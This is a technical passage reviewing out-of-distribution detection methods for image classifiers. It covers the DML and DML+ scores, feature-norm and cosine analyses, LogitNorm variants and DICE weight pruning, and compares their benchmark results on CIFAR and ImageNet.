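| Faint | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | 0.894 | 0.71 | 1 |

The OOD input has the highest max-logit because its feature vector is long, and MaxCosine alone ranks it below the ID inputs. But the norm, unlike MaxCosine, can distinguish the faint input from a real member of class A. Faint inputs matter in practice because unfamiliar images often produce weak activations, as Pearce and colleagues found.

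Zhang and Xiang attribute the difference in performance between MSP and MaxLogit mainly to the feature norm, which they say the softmax largely removes. This is only partly right, because weaker activations also shrink the gaps between logits, which lowers MSP.

### The DML score

Decoupling MaxLogit, or DML, replaces the product with a weighted sum:

DML = λ · MaxCosine + MaxNorm

Before adding the two parts, Zhang and Xiang divide each by its sum over the ID data. Dividing by the ID average instead gives the same ranking and makes the scores easier to read, since an average ID input then scores 1 on both parts.

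Zhang and Xiang choose λ after training by testing the score on Gaussian noise, as Sun and colleagues did for ReAct's ceiling. This assumes that the norm is about as informative for photographs as for noise.

In the four-unit example, the OOD input has a MaxCosine of 0.76 and a MaxNorm of 1.80 after division by the averages of the two ID inputs. Its DML score is 0.76λ + 1.80, while each ID input scores λ + 1, so the ID inputs rank higher only when λ exceeds about 3.4. If the third activation were 10 instead of 5, λ would have to exceed about 9.8. For any fixed λ, a large enough spike pushes the OOD input above the ID inputs, because the norm has no upper limit.

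No value of λ makes DML rank inputs exactly as max-logit does. Suppose three inputs have scaled cosines of 1, 0.8 and 0.5, and scaled norms of 1, 1.25 and 2. Each product is 1, so max-logit ranks the inputs equally. DML ranks the first and third equally only if λ = 2, but then they each score 3 and the second scores 2.85.

Comparing DML with max-logit therefore tests two changes, the new weighting and the switch from multiplying to adding. A weighted product, MaxCosine^λ × MaxNorm, would have isolated the effect of the weighting, because it equals max-logit when λ = 1. The switch matters little for inputs close to the ID average, since the product of two numbers near 1 is roughly their sum minus 1.

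Even λ = 1 does not give the cosine and the norm equal influence, because dividing by the averages equalises their typical size but not their variation. If the norm varies by 20% between inputs and the cosine by only 5%, the norm will largely determine the ranking.

### What the split adds to an ordinary network

Zhang and Xiang tested the scores on a WideResNet-40-2, a forty-layer image network, trained on CIFAR-100. Averaged over six OOD sets, MaxCosine had an AUROC of 81.78%, slightly above max-logit's 80.96%, while MaxNorm had only 56.93%. DML reached 82.34%, a gain of 1.38 points over max-logit. Dropping the norm altogether provides 0.82 points of that gain, and adding it back with a better weight provides the other 0.56.

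The average FPR95 got slightly worse, rising from 73.09% to 73.98%. The results for each OOD set show why.

| OOD set | AUROC, max-logit | AUROC, DML | FPR95, max-logit | FPR95, DML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 76.55 | 79.57 | 82.30 | 82.63 |
| House numbers | 83.67 | 83.85 | 76.50 | 76.21 |
| LSUN-Crop | 92.86 | 87.57 | 42.50 | 60.28 |
| LSUN-Resize | 79.08 | 82.88 | 76.50 | 71.31 |
| iSUN | 78.05 | 82.25 | 78.50 | 73.38 |
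| Places | 75.52 | 77.91 | 82.30 | 80.13 |

DML raised FPR95 by 18 points on LSUN-Crop, where clipping also did harm, and lowered it by an average of 2.5 points on the other five sets. It helped on LSUN-Resize, even though that set contains scenes from the same collection as LSUN-Crop, shrunk instead of cropped.

The results for GradNorm, another detector in the same comparison, suggest an explanation. GradNorm measures the size of the gradient from pushing the softmax output towards equal probabilities. For the weights of class k, this gradient is (pₖ − 1/K)h, so its total size across classes is the size of h multiplied by how far the probabilities are from equal. GradNorm therefore also multiplies a measure of strength by a measure of confidence. Zhang and Xiang report that its AUROC was 90.72% on LSUN-Crop but only 34.18% on LSUN-Resize, far below chance.

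MSP was well above chance on both sets, so the reversal probably comes from the size of the activations. Cropped scenes seem to produce weaker activations than CIFAR-100 images, and shrunken scenes stronger ones. No single λ can suit both, because a high λ discards size information that is useful for cropped scenes but misleading for shrunken ones.

Results on other CIFAR networks are similarly mixed. AUROC rose by 1.8 points for a CIFAR-10 WideResNet, 1.5 for a CIFAR-100 ResNet-34 and 0.2 for a CIFAR-100 DenseNet. FPR95 fell for the ResNet-34 but rose slightly for the other two.

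On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, DML lowered FPR95 relative to max-logit on all four OOD datasets that Sun and colleagues used for ReAct. It raised average AUROC by less than a point.

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 81.81 | 68.77 |
| Max-logit | 86.60 | 61.16 |
| Energy | 87.07 | 58.70 |
| DML | 87.28 | 54.74 |
| GradNorm | 87.63 | 40.70 |

GradNorm beats DML on both measures, by 14 points in FPR95, but its AUROC was only 52.84% on the CIFAR-100 WideResNet, where the norm was nearly uninformative. The norm appears much more useful on this ImageNet network, although it still works best combined with the cosine. DML had its lowest AUROC with λ set to zero, which leaves only MaxNorm, and giving the cosine some weight raised it by more than two points.

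### The missing ReAct results

Zhang and Xiang name ReAct among their baselines but leave it out of the main tables. In their supplement, they report that ReAct has an AUROC of 48.75% on ImageNet, slightly worse than guessing, and an FPR95 of 90.57%. Sun and colleagues had reported 92.95% and 31.43% for ReAct with the same type of network and the same OOD sets.

The two groups' energy scores differ by less than a point on both measures, so their baselines were almost the same. A badly chosen ceiling could explain much of the discrepancy, since ReAct performed close to guessing in Sun and colleagues' own tests when the ceiling was far too low. A fixed ceiling carried over from another network could be just as unsuitable. Zhang and Xiang do not report the ceiling they used. They trained their ResNet-50 from scratch, to an accuracy of 72.18%, so its activations may differ from those of Sun and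 colleagues' network.

Either way, the experiment is weak evidence against clipping. If the earlier ReAct figures are the right comparison, clipping beats DML by almost 6 points in AUROC and 23 in FPR95.

### DML+: retraining the network

Because MaxNorm was so weak on the ordinary CIFAR-100 network, Zhang and Xiang also changed the training. Their extended method, DML+, uses two networks, both with a cosine classifier as the final layer. A cosine classifier divides h and each wₖ by their lengths, and computes the logit as

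zₖ = s · cos(wₖ, h)

with a fixed scale s, here 40. An ordinary network can reduce its training loss by lengthening the activation vectors of examples it already classifies correctly, while neglecting the difficult ones. With a cosine classifier, lengthening h has no effect on the loss, so the network has to improve the angles.

*Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019) had already brought cosine classifiers to OOD detection from face recognition and related fields. Its network predicts the scale s itself.

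The two networks differ in their loss functions. Focal loss multiplies the usual loss for each example by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability of the correct class. With γ = 2, the loss falls to 1% of its usual value at p = 0.9 but only to 25% at p = 0.5, so training concentrates on difficult examples. Center loss instead adds a penalty for the squared distance between each activation vector and the average for its class, which makes the classes more compact.

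Zhang and Xiang use two measures to explain why these losses help. WFC, for within-class feature convergence, compares the spread of activation vectors inside classes with the spread between class averages:

WFC = trace(Σ_W Σ_B†) / K

Σ_W and Σ_B are the within-class and between-class covariance matrices, and † denotes the pseudo-inverse. CFC sums, over all classes, the distance between each class's average activation vector and its weight vector, after rescaling both. A lower WFC means more compact classes, and a lower CFC means activations that align better with the weights.

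Zhang and Xiang ran the scores on six CIFAR-100 networks, with the following AUROCs over the six OOD sets.

| Classifier and loss | WFC | CFC | MSP | Max-logit | MaxCosine | MaxNorm | DML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, standard | 3778 | 0.789 | 76.21 | 80.96 | 81.78 | 56.93 | 82.34 |
| Linear, focal | 4115 | 0.75 | 82.06 | 80.18 | 81.52 | 43.85 | 83.14 |
| Linear, center | 2106 | 0.69 | 74.92 | 78.98 | 78.96 | 64.88 | 80.34 |
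| Cosine, standard | 396 | 0.618 | 82.91 | 82.53 | 84.14 | 76.39 | 85.34 |
| Cosine, focal | 554 | 0.47 | 82.42 | 83.41 | 90.90 | 69.85 | 89.38 |
| Cosine, center | 251 | 1.17 | 89.60 | 89.62 | 77.40 | 89.85 | 89.86 |

MaxNorm improves every time WFC falls. The link between CFC and MaxCosine is weaker. It holds among the three cosine classifiers but reverses among the linear ones, where the network with the lowest CFC also has the lowest MaxCosine AUROC. Zhang and Xiang also prove that both measures reach zero when the standard loss reaches its theoretical minimum. But the focal and center losses share that minimum, so the theorem can't be used to predict which loss will give the better detector. The evidence for the two measures is therefore mainly a correlation across a small number of networks.

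DML+ takes MaxCosine from the focal-loss network and MaxNorm from the center-loss network, divides each by its sum over the ID data, and adds them with λ = 1. It takes the predicted class from the center-loss network. Tuning λ on noise raised AUROC on textures from 89.70% to just 89.82%, so Zhang and Xiang left it at 1.

### How much comes from retraining

DML+ reached an AUROC of 91.57% on CIFAR-100 and 93.16% on ImageNet, with an ImageNet FPR95 of 29.79%. Most of the improvement comes from retraining. On CIFAR-100, using the center-loss network with a cosine classifier raises plain max-logit's AUROC from 80.96% to 89.62%, and DML adds only 0.24 points on that network.

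Another simple alternative is to apply the Mahalanobis score to the focal-loss network, as Zhang and Xiang did. The score measures how far h lies from the nearest class average, relative to the spread of the training data. This approach reached 91.21%, almost as high as DML+, with one network instead of two.

On ImageNet, MaxNorm on the center-loss network alone reached 92.35% AUROC and 30.46% FPR95. It beat DML+ on three of the four OOD sets. The exception was textures, where adding the second network lowered FPR95 from 50.57% to 36.31%. Combining the networks can also hurt on CIFAR-100. With a ResNet-34, DML+ scored 87.88%, below the 89.06% of the focal-loss network alone, because the center-loss network was almost five points weaker and received the same weight.

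DML+ uses two networks, which could improve detection just by averaging out their individual errors. As a control, Zhang and Xiang trained two ordinary CIFAR-10 networks from different random starts and averaged their logits. Average AUROC over eight OOD sets rose from about 89.3% to 91.63%, slightly above DML on a single network, while DML+ reached 97.09%. Averaging alone therefore doesn't explain DML+'s result. Combining the two scores doesn't explain much of it either, since MaxNorm on the center-loss network averages 96.4% on the same eight sets.

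The gains also depend on how close the OOD images are to the training classes. With CIFAR-10 images as the OOD inputs for the CIFAR-100 networks, max-logit on the ordinary network scored 76.88%, DML 77.76% and DML+ 76.69%. Each retrained network scored lower alone, at 74.56% for focal loss and 73.20% for center loss. For ImageNet, Zhang and Xiang count the iNaturalist plants as near-OOD, but *OpenOOD v1.5* counts them as far-OOD. Their ImageNet results are therefore little evidence of how the method performs on that benchmark's harder near-OOD sets.

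Retraining can also hurt other scores. Under the standard loss, replacing the linear classifier with a cosine classifier lowered the energy score's AUROC from 81.08% to 75.55%.

### Do OOD inputs have larger or smaller norms?

An OOD input can have the spikes in a few units that ReAct targets and still have a smaller feature norm than ID inputs, as MaxNorm assumes. For example, an ID input with 100 units at 1 has a norm of 10, while an OOD input with one unit at 5 and the other 99 at 0.5 has a norm of about 7.1. The OOD input can still get the larger logit if its predicted class has a large weight on the spiking unit.

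Zhang and Xiang plotted average feature norms during training on CIFAR-100, and OOD images had a lower average than ID test images throughout. They write that this guarantees MaxNorm's effectiveness, but a difference in averages guarantees little. MaxNorm's AUROC was only 56.93% on the ordinary network. It was 43.85% on the network trained with a linear classifier and focal loss, so OOD inputs tended to have larger norms than ID inputs on that network.

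Other measurements mostly find smaller OOD norms. Abrahao (2026), in *GEODE*, measured activation vectors in a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 after subtracting their overall average.

| Inputs | Norm relative to ID training images | Highest cosine with a class average |
|---|---|---|
| ID training images | 1.000 | 0.958 |
| Near-OOD | 0.836 | 0.719 |
| Far-OOD | 0.761 | 0.699 |

Both the norm and the cosine fall for OOD inputs, and the cosine falls by a larger proportion. The comparison somewhat overstates both drops, because a network fits its training images more closely than new images of the same classes.

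Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with only two penultimate units so they could plot its activations directly. The activations for house numbers clustered near the origin, so their norms were small. But Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, observed that OOD norms can be large enough to inflate the score, as seems to happen with the shrunken LSUN scenes.

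Training strongly affects these differences. *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization* (Haas, Yolland and Rabus, 2023) compares ordinary networks with ones that divide h by its length during training but not testing. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the average norm was nearly the same for CIFAR-10 test images, house numbers, random noise and images with scrambled pixels. Haas and colleagues attribute this to the standard loss, which reaches its minimum only when all training activations have equal length. They suggest that the network meets this condition by producing similar norms for any image.

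After training with normalization, ID norms were much larger than OOD norms. The table gives the AUROC of the norm alone, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data.

| Network | House numbers, ordinary | House numbers, normalized | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 82.4 | 95.8 | 84.4 | 88.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 77.8 | 97.4 | 81.0 | 88.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 85.8 | 98.6 | 77.7 | 90.4 |

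Even the ordinary networks are well above chance here, so small differences in norm can be fairly consistent. With normalized training, the norm alone did about as well as max-logit. Across fifteen ResNet-18 networks, the norm averaged 97.4% on house numbers and 88.7% on CIFAR-100, while max-logit averaged 96.9% and 88.8%. Zhang and Xiang's center-loss network shows the same pattern, with MaxNorm, max-logit and DML within a quarter of a point of each other.

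Haas and colleagues propose a geometric mechanism. If the loss depends only on the direction of h, changing the length of h does not change the loss, so the gradient is perpendicular to h. By Pythagoras' theorem, a step of size d perpendicular to a vector of length r lengthens the vector to √(r² + d²). The features that training moves most should therefore end up longest. Haas and colleagues followed features through training and found that those with the largest final norms had changed most, whereas ordinary networks did not show this pattern.

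This explanation is incomplete because training updates the network's weights and changes h only indirectly. It also doesn't directly explain why h stays short for unfamiliar images. Haas and colleagues speculate that common features receive more updates and that unfamiliar images contain fewer of these features. A cosine classifier removes the length of h from the loss in the same way, which probably explains why switching to one raised MaxNorm from 56.93% to 76.39% in Zhang and Xiang's tests.

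The two groups disagree about what makes the norm useful. Zhang and Xiang expect MaxNorm to work best when ID inputs have similar norms. Haas and colleagues found that ID norms varied more after normalized training, but detection still improved because the gap between ID and OOD norms grew even more.

In *Simple and Effective Out-of-Distribution Detection via Cosine-based Softmax Loss*, Noh, Jeong and Lee found the same effect in a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. ID and OOD norms overlapped heavily after ordinary training but very little after training with a cosine classifier. When they blended CIFAR-10 images with images of house numbers, the norm fell steadily as the share of house numbers grew.

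Their theoretical argument is less convincing. They write the probability of a class, given that the input is ID, as a fraction with the probability of being ID in the denominator. The cosine logit is also a fraction, with ‖h‖ in the denominator, so they infer that ‖h‖ is proportional to the probability of being ID. But equal fractions can have different denominators, as 1/2 and 2/4 do, so only the experiment supports their claim.

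### Normalizing the logits during training

LogitNorm, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2022, normalizes the vector of logits z instead of the activations. Its training loss for an example of class y is

−log [ exp(z_y / (τ‖z‖)) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / (τ‖z‖)) ]

where τ is a fixed temperature. The logits (4, 0) and (8, 0) now give the same loss, so the network can no longer reduce the loss by making every logit larger. Without the normalization, the loss would fall from 0.018 to 0.0003.

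Ding and colleagues show that ‖z‖ is roughly proportional to ‖h‖, so LogitNorm in effect scales each example by its distance from the origin. They find that this squeezes the activations into a few dominant directions, which loses information and slightly lowers classification accuracy. Their own version, ELogitNorm, divides the logits by the average distance from h to the decision boundaries between the predicted class and the others:

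D(h) = average over i of |z_max − zᵢ| / ‖w_max − wᵢ‖

In the four-unit example, this distance is 1.79 for each ID input and 0.89 for the OOD input, even though the OOD input has the longest activation vector. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with each loss and used MSP as the score.

| Training loss | Near-OOD AUROC | Near-OOD FPR95 | Far-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
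| Standard | 76.02 | 65.68 | 85.23 | 51.45 |
| LogitNorm | 74.62 | 68.56 | 91.54 | 31.32 |
| ELogitNorm | 76.88 | 64.54 | 93.19 | 27.74 |

As with DML+, the large gains are on far-OOD inputs. LogitNorm made near-OOD detection worse, and ELogitNorm improved it by less than a point.

Abrahao reports that LogitNorm gets worse with longer training because it interferes with neural collapse. Published figures are consistent with such a decline. With MSP on near-OOD inputs for CIFAR-10, LogitNorm reached 92.33% after 100 epochs in Ding and colleagues' tests, but 89.74% after 200 epochs in Abrahao's. The two set-ups may differ in other ways.

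Abrahao's own method, GEODE, links norm and cosine during training. It creates artificial OOD activations by shuffling each unit's values among the images in a batch, then trains the network to give each one a target norm of

t = 0.2 · s² · r

where s is its highest cosine with a class average and r is the average ID norm. An artificial input with s = 0.7 should thus have about a tenth of the usual norm, and one that resembles no class almost none. On CIFAR-10, this raised the energy score's near-OOD AUROC from 87.58% to 92.30%. On CIFAR-100 the gain was only 0.22 points over an ordinary network trained for equally long.

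### Independent tests of the cosine and of DML

Nguyen and colleagues tested the cosine without the norm on their own networks. They compared the unmodified network with two variants. One uses cosines to the class weights, as MaxCosine does, and the other uses cosines to the average activation vector of each class.

| Network and ID data | Unmodified | Cosine to weights | Cosine to class averages |
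|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-40-2, CIFAR-10 | 91.29 | 92.49 | 92.49 |
| WideResNet-40-2, CIFAR-100 | 77.39 | 79.77 | 86.95 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 94.62 | 94.40 | 96.40 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 80.28 | 75.01 | 89.11 |

The WideResNet results support Zhang and Xiang's finding, but on the CIFAR-100 DenseNet the cosine to the weights lowered AUROC by five points. Cosines to class averages did at least as well in all four cases and improved the CIFAR-100 results by about nine points. Under complete neural collapse, class averages and weights would point in the same directions and the two scores would match. The large differences on CIFAR-100 show that these networks are far from that state, so the class weights may be a poor reference for measuring direction.

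Later work on the Mahalanobis score also separates feature norm from direction. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) finds that feature norms vary strongly within and between classes in some transformer networks. Inputs with small norms get small Mahalanobis distances whether they are ID or OOD, so the detector accepts the many OOD inputs with small norms. Normalizing the activations before computing the distance removes this problem. Max-logit has the opposite problem, since it accepts OOD inputs with large norms.

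However, complete normalization is not always best. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) adjusts the lengths of activation vectors by a variable amount without changing their directions. The best amount depends on the network, as the best λ does in DML, but a rule that uses only ID data can choose it. In most settings, choosing the amount this way did better than any fixed normalization.

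Few researchers have tested DML itself. Krumpl and colleagues ran 21 detectors, including max-logit, GradNorm and ReAct but not DML, on 56 differently trained ImageNet networks. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (Kahya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes DML among 40 baselines for detecting unfamiliar tissue on microscope slides. The paper's method beat all 40, and DML was not among the five best baselines on whole-slide data. The classifier in the main comparison had only two classes, both types of lung cancer, so the result may not carry over to networks with a hundred or a thousand classes.

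## DICE: keeping the final-layer weights that contribute most

DICE, short for Directed Sparsification, sets most of the final layer's weights to zero and leaves the activations unchanged. Sun and Li (2021) examined the products of weight and activation that add up to a logit in a CIFAR-10 network. On ID pictures, a small share of the units supplied most of the aeroplane logit. OOD pictures of house numbers also activated many of the other units, by amounts that varied widely from picture to picture. Sun and Li regard these extra contributions as noise, and DICE removes the weights that produce them. Sun describes the method as a follow-up to ReAct that considers weights and activations jointly.

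### The algorithm

For each unit i and class k, DICE computes the average contribution over the ID data:

Vᵢₖ = average of (wₖᵢ · hᵢ)

DICE ranks these values across all units and classes together, keeps the weights with the largest values and sets the rest to zero. The biases are unchanged. The OOD score is the energy score of the new logits. As with ReAct, the original final layer can still classify the accepted inputs.

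The sparsity p is the fraction of weights that DICE removes. The final layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50 has about two million weights (2,048 × 1,000), so DICE keeps about 614,000 of them when p is 0.7. Sun and Li tested six values of p between 0.1 and 0.99 on Gaussian noise and chose 0.9 for both CIFAR datasets and 0.7 for ImageNet.

DICE ranks weights by their signed average contribution, so it removes those with the most negative contributions first. Because a weight is the same for every input, its average contribution is the weight times the unit's average activation. The ID data therefore affects the ranking only through each unit's average activation. A unit that responds strongly to a single class out of a thousand has a low average, even if that class depends on it. If all units have similar averages, as Sun and colleagues found for ImageNet photographs, the ranking is close to a ranking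 of the weights themselves, from most positive to most negative.

### Combining DICE with clipping

In the four-unit example, each unit's average activation over the two ID inputs is 1, so each weight's contribution equals the weight itself. Keeping the four largest of the eight contributions leaves class A with weights (1, 1, 0, 0) and class B with (0, 0, 1, 1). Both ID inputs keep their top logit of 4 and their energy of 4.02. The OOD input, with activations (1, 0, 5, 0), changes as follows.

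| Method | Logit A | Logit B | Energy | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 5.5 | 5.63 | 88% |
| DICE | 1 | 5 | 5.02 | 98% |
| Clipping at 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.97 | 62% |
| DICE and clipping at 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.31 | 73% |

DICE alone lowers the top logit only from 5.5 to 5, so the OOD input still ranks above the ID inputs. DICE removes the 0.5 that the first unit adds to class B, but the spike is in the third unit, whose weight for class B is among the four that DICE keeps. Clipping alone shrinks the spike but leaves the first unit's contribution in place, which lowers the top logit to 2.5. Using both methods lowers it to 2.

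By contrast, DICE makes MSP worse at detecting the OOD input in this example. It removes the third unit's contribution to class A, which widens the gap between the two logits and makes the network as confident on the OOD input as on the ID inputs. But on a network trained on CIFAR-10, Sun and Li found that DICE lowered the average FPR95 of MSP from 48.73% to 43.67%.

Pruning also makes clipping more predictable. If at least 30% of the final layer's weights have positive average contributions, a sparsity of 0.7 leaves only positive weights. Clipping an activation can then never raise a logit, and every class that keeps at least one weight has a positive weight sum, as the theory of ReAct requires. Without clipping, DICE sets no upper limit on the logits, so a large activation in a unit that keeps a weight can still push the score arbitrarily high.

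### Results on CIFAR and ImageNet

Sun and Li tested DICE on CIFAR-100 with a DenseNet that has 342 penultimate units, and averaged the results over six OOD sets. FPR95 was 49.72% with DICE, compared with 68.45% with the plain energy score and 62.27% with ReAct. DICE also raised AUROC from the energy score's 81.19% to 87.23%. On CIFAR-10, FPR95 fell less, from 26.55% to 20.83%.

DICE did especially well on the cropped LSUN scenes, where clipping and DML had both made detection worse. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, DICE cut FPR95 on cropped LSUN from 14.72% to 0.93%, while ReAct raised it to 25.55%. But DICE did not help on Places, where FPR95 went from 79.20% to 79.58%. For the CIFAR-10 network, pruning raised FPR95 on Places by about nine percentage points.

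For ImageNet, Sun and Li used a ResNet-50 and the same four OOD sets as in the ReAct experiments. The table gives FPR95.

| OOD set | Energy | ReAct | DICE | DICE with ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 55.72 | 20.38 | 25.63 | 18.64 |
| SUN | 59.26 | 24.20 | 35.15 | 25.45 |
| Places | 64.92 | 33.85 | 46.49 | 36.86 |
| Textures | 53.72 | 47.30 | 31.72 | 28.07 |
| Average | 58.41 | 31.43 | 34.75 | 27.25 |

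DICE alone lowers average FPR95 by almost 24 points, slightly less than ReAct does. Combining DICE with ReAct lowers it 4.18 points further than ReAct alone (Sun and Li's text gives 5.78, which doesn't match their table). Nearly all of this gain comes from textures, where FPR95 drops by 19 points. On SUN and Places, the combination is slightly worse than ReAct alone. VRA, which clips large activations and also removes small ones, gains and loses in the same pattern. Textures may trigger many weak contributions that clipping does not reduce.

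### Contribution against magnitude

The usual way to prune a network is to remove the weights with the smallest absolute values. Sun and Li compared DICE with this rule and three others, applying each to the final layer of the ImageNet network at a sparsity of 0.7. One of those three removes whole units, starting with those that have the shortest outgoing weight vectors. The last two columns give the corresponding results for the CIFAR networks.

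| What the rule removes | ImageNet AUROC | ImageNet FPR95 | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.17 | 58.41 | 26.55 | 68.45 |
| Random weights | 76.55 | 76.28 | 62.12 | 77.48 |
| Random units | 64.98 | 83.91 | 86.63 | 85.56 |
| Smallest weights | 87.08 | 52.81 | 24.25 | 59.93 |
| Units with small weights | 49.15 | 90.80 | 26.55 | 68.48 |
| Lowest contributions (DICE) | 90.77 | 34.75 | 20.83 | 49.72 |

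Removing weights at random makes detection much worse, so sparsity alone does not improve it. Removing the smallest weights helps a little on ImageNet, but DICE's FPR95 is 18 points lower than this method's with the same number of weights. Sun and Li attribute the difference to large negative weights, which DICE removes and pruning by magnitude keeps. They argue that these weights pass noise from irrelevant units into the logits.

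They also compared several ways of choosing which contributions to keep on the CIFAR networks. On CIFAR-100, the FPR95 was 99.70% when keeping only the lowest contributions, 59.93% when keeping both the highest and the lowest, and 77.48% when choosing at random. The last two results are identical to those for removing the smallest weights and removing random weights, respectively, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They are probably the same experiments under different names, so they don't provide additional evidence.

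The results at different sparsities more strongly support the explanation based on negative weights. The last column gives the pruned ImageNet network's accuracy on ID photographs.

| Sparsity | FPR95 | AUROC | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.41 | 86.17 | 75.20 |
| 0.1 | 40.25 | 89.44 | 73.38 |
| 0.3 | 34.70 | 90.69 | 73.57 |
| 0.5 | 34.58 | 90.80 | 73.80 |
| 0.7 | 34.75 | 90.77 | 73.82 |
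| 0.9 | 40.10 | 89.09 | 73.36 |
| 0.99 | 75.79 | 66.07 | 63.28 |

Removing the lowest tenth of the contributions gives 18 of the 24 points that DICE gains at a sparsity of 0.7. In a layer whose weights average about zero, that tenth should consist almost entirely of strongly negative weights. On CIFAR-10, FPR95 stays between 21.75% and 21.92% at every sparsity from 0.1 to 0.9, so nearly all of the benefit there also comes from removing the first tenth. Sun and Li did not test a rule that removes only the negative weights, but these results suggest that it would do about as well as DICE.

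It is less clear that negative weights do harm by adding noise to OOD scores. After ReLU, a negative weight can only lower a logit, so removing it can only raise the energy score, for both ID and OOD inputs. If the first tenth of the removed weights are all negative, FPR95 can fall only when the threshold rises by more than the scores of many OOD inputs. The threshold depends on the ID inputs with the lowest scores, so negative weights may do much of their harm by lowering those inputs' scores.

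The comparison used the sparsity that suited DICE for every rule, so pruning by magnitude might do better at another setting. *Optimal Parameter and Neuron Pruning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this weakness by trying several sparsities for each competing rule and reporting the best result. Again, removing the smallest weights beat random removal but did worse than a rule that accounts for how the network uses each weight on ID data.

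On ImageNet, removing whole units with small weights is worse than removing units at random, but on CIFAR it changes almost nothing. Many units in the CIFAR networks probably contribute very little to any class, whereas the ImageNet network seems to depend on its units with small weights.

### Does lower variance explain the gain?

Sun and Li explain the improvement as a reduction in variance. Write a logit as the sum of its contributions v₁, …, vₘ, ordered from the lowest ID average to the highest, and suppose that on OOD inputs they are independent random variables with variances σ₁², …, σₘ². Variances of independent variables add up, so removing the first t contributions lowers the variance of the logit by

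σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₜ²

The lemma is correct, but it holds equally for any other t contributions. Removing contributions at random also lowers the variance under these assumptions, yet it makes detection worse. The lemma therefore doesn't explain why the highest contributions should be kept.

ReLU offers a partial reason. If a weight is positive, its contribution is never negative, so its ID average can exceed its OOD average by at most the ID average itself. A weight with a small positive ID average therefore adds little to the gap between average ID and OOD logits, though it may still add a lot of variation. Suppose a weight supplies a share a of the gap and a share b of the OOD variance. Removing it multiplies the ratio of the gap to the OOD standard deviation by

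(1 − a) / √(1 − b)

For small shares, this is greater than 1 when a is less than about half of b. A weight that supplies 4% of the variance and 1% of the gap should be removed, because removing it raises the ratio by 1%. If it supplies 3% of the gap, it should be kept, because removing it would lower the ratio by 1%. DICE's ranking limits a but gives no information about b, since it uses no OOD data. The limit is also loose, because the averages cover all ID inputs, while an input's score depends mostly on its predicted class. A unit that contributes little on average can still contribute a lot to the score of one class.

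The assumption that contributions are independent also matters. If one contribution is always the exact negative of another, their sum is always zero, and removing either one increases the variance. Something similar could happen in a real network, since stronger activations overall make positive contributions more positive and negative ones more negative. DICE removes the negative contributions first, which would remove some of this cancellation.

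Sun and Li therefore extend the formula to include covariances. They measured the aeroplane logit of their CIFAR-10 network on images of house numbers and found that pruning reduced its variance by 4.6. Most covariances were close to zero. This measurement confirms the reduction for only one class and one OOD set.

The DICE paper also states that lower variance in each logit widens the gap between ID and OOD scores. That doesn't follow, because a logit's variance can change without changing its mean. For the means, the paper relies on the measured average top logit on CIFAR-100 minus its average over the six OOD sets.

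| Sparsity | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between means | 6.67 | 7.36 | 8.04 | 7.99 | 7.28 | 7.92 |

Pruning widens the gap at every sparsity, though the gap does not grow steadily. Its size alone is hard to interpret, because doubling every logit would double the gap without improving the detector. But Sun and Li also found that pruning reduced the standard deviation of the OOD energy scores relative to the ID mean, so the wider gap does not seem to be just a change of scale.

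Variance could still affect the means through the largest logit. When an input resembles no class, its top logit is the highest of many noisy values. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.5 for ten draws. Less noise would therefore lower the top logits of OOD inputs, especially when there are many classes. This would fit the larger gain on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. However, Sun and Li did not test it, and the logits of similar classes are not independent.

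Guglielmo and Masana provide indirect evidence that less variation in scores can improve detection even when the gap between the ID and OOD means shrinks. Their method, RAS, replaces an input's largest activation with the average largest activation of ID inputs, does the same for the second largest, and so on. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, it reduced the standard deviation of the energy score from 4.38 to 3.12 for ID inputs and from 2.48 to 1.87 for OOD inputs. The gap between the means fell from 4.85 to 4.39, but the average AUROC rose by 2.86 points.

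### One mask for all classes

Because DICE ranks all the weights together, it can remove every weight of a class whose contributions are all low. That class's logit then equals its bias for every input. *Comprehensive OOD Detection Improvements* (Lakkapragada, Raff and colleagues, 2024) identified this flaw and proposed DICE-COL, which removes the same fraction of weights from each class. They tested it at a sparsity of 0.9 with the OpenOOD v1.5 networks and test sets. The table gives AUROC, with the energy score's results from the same benchmark for comparison.

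| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 82.5 | 90.9 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| DICE | 78.3 | 84.2 | 81.8 | 90.8 | 73.1 | 91.0 |
| DICE-COL | 84.2 | 88.4 | 81.7 | 90.8 | 73.7 | 90.9 |

On CIFAR-10, DICE is more than nine points worse than the plain energy score on near-OOD inputs. Separate masks recover about six of those points, so removing whole classes can explain only part of the gap. On the two ImageNet collections, separate masks make almost no difference.

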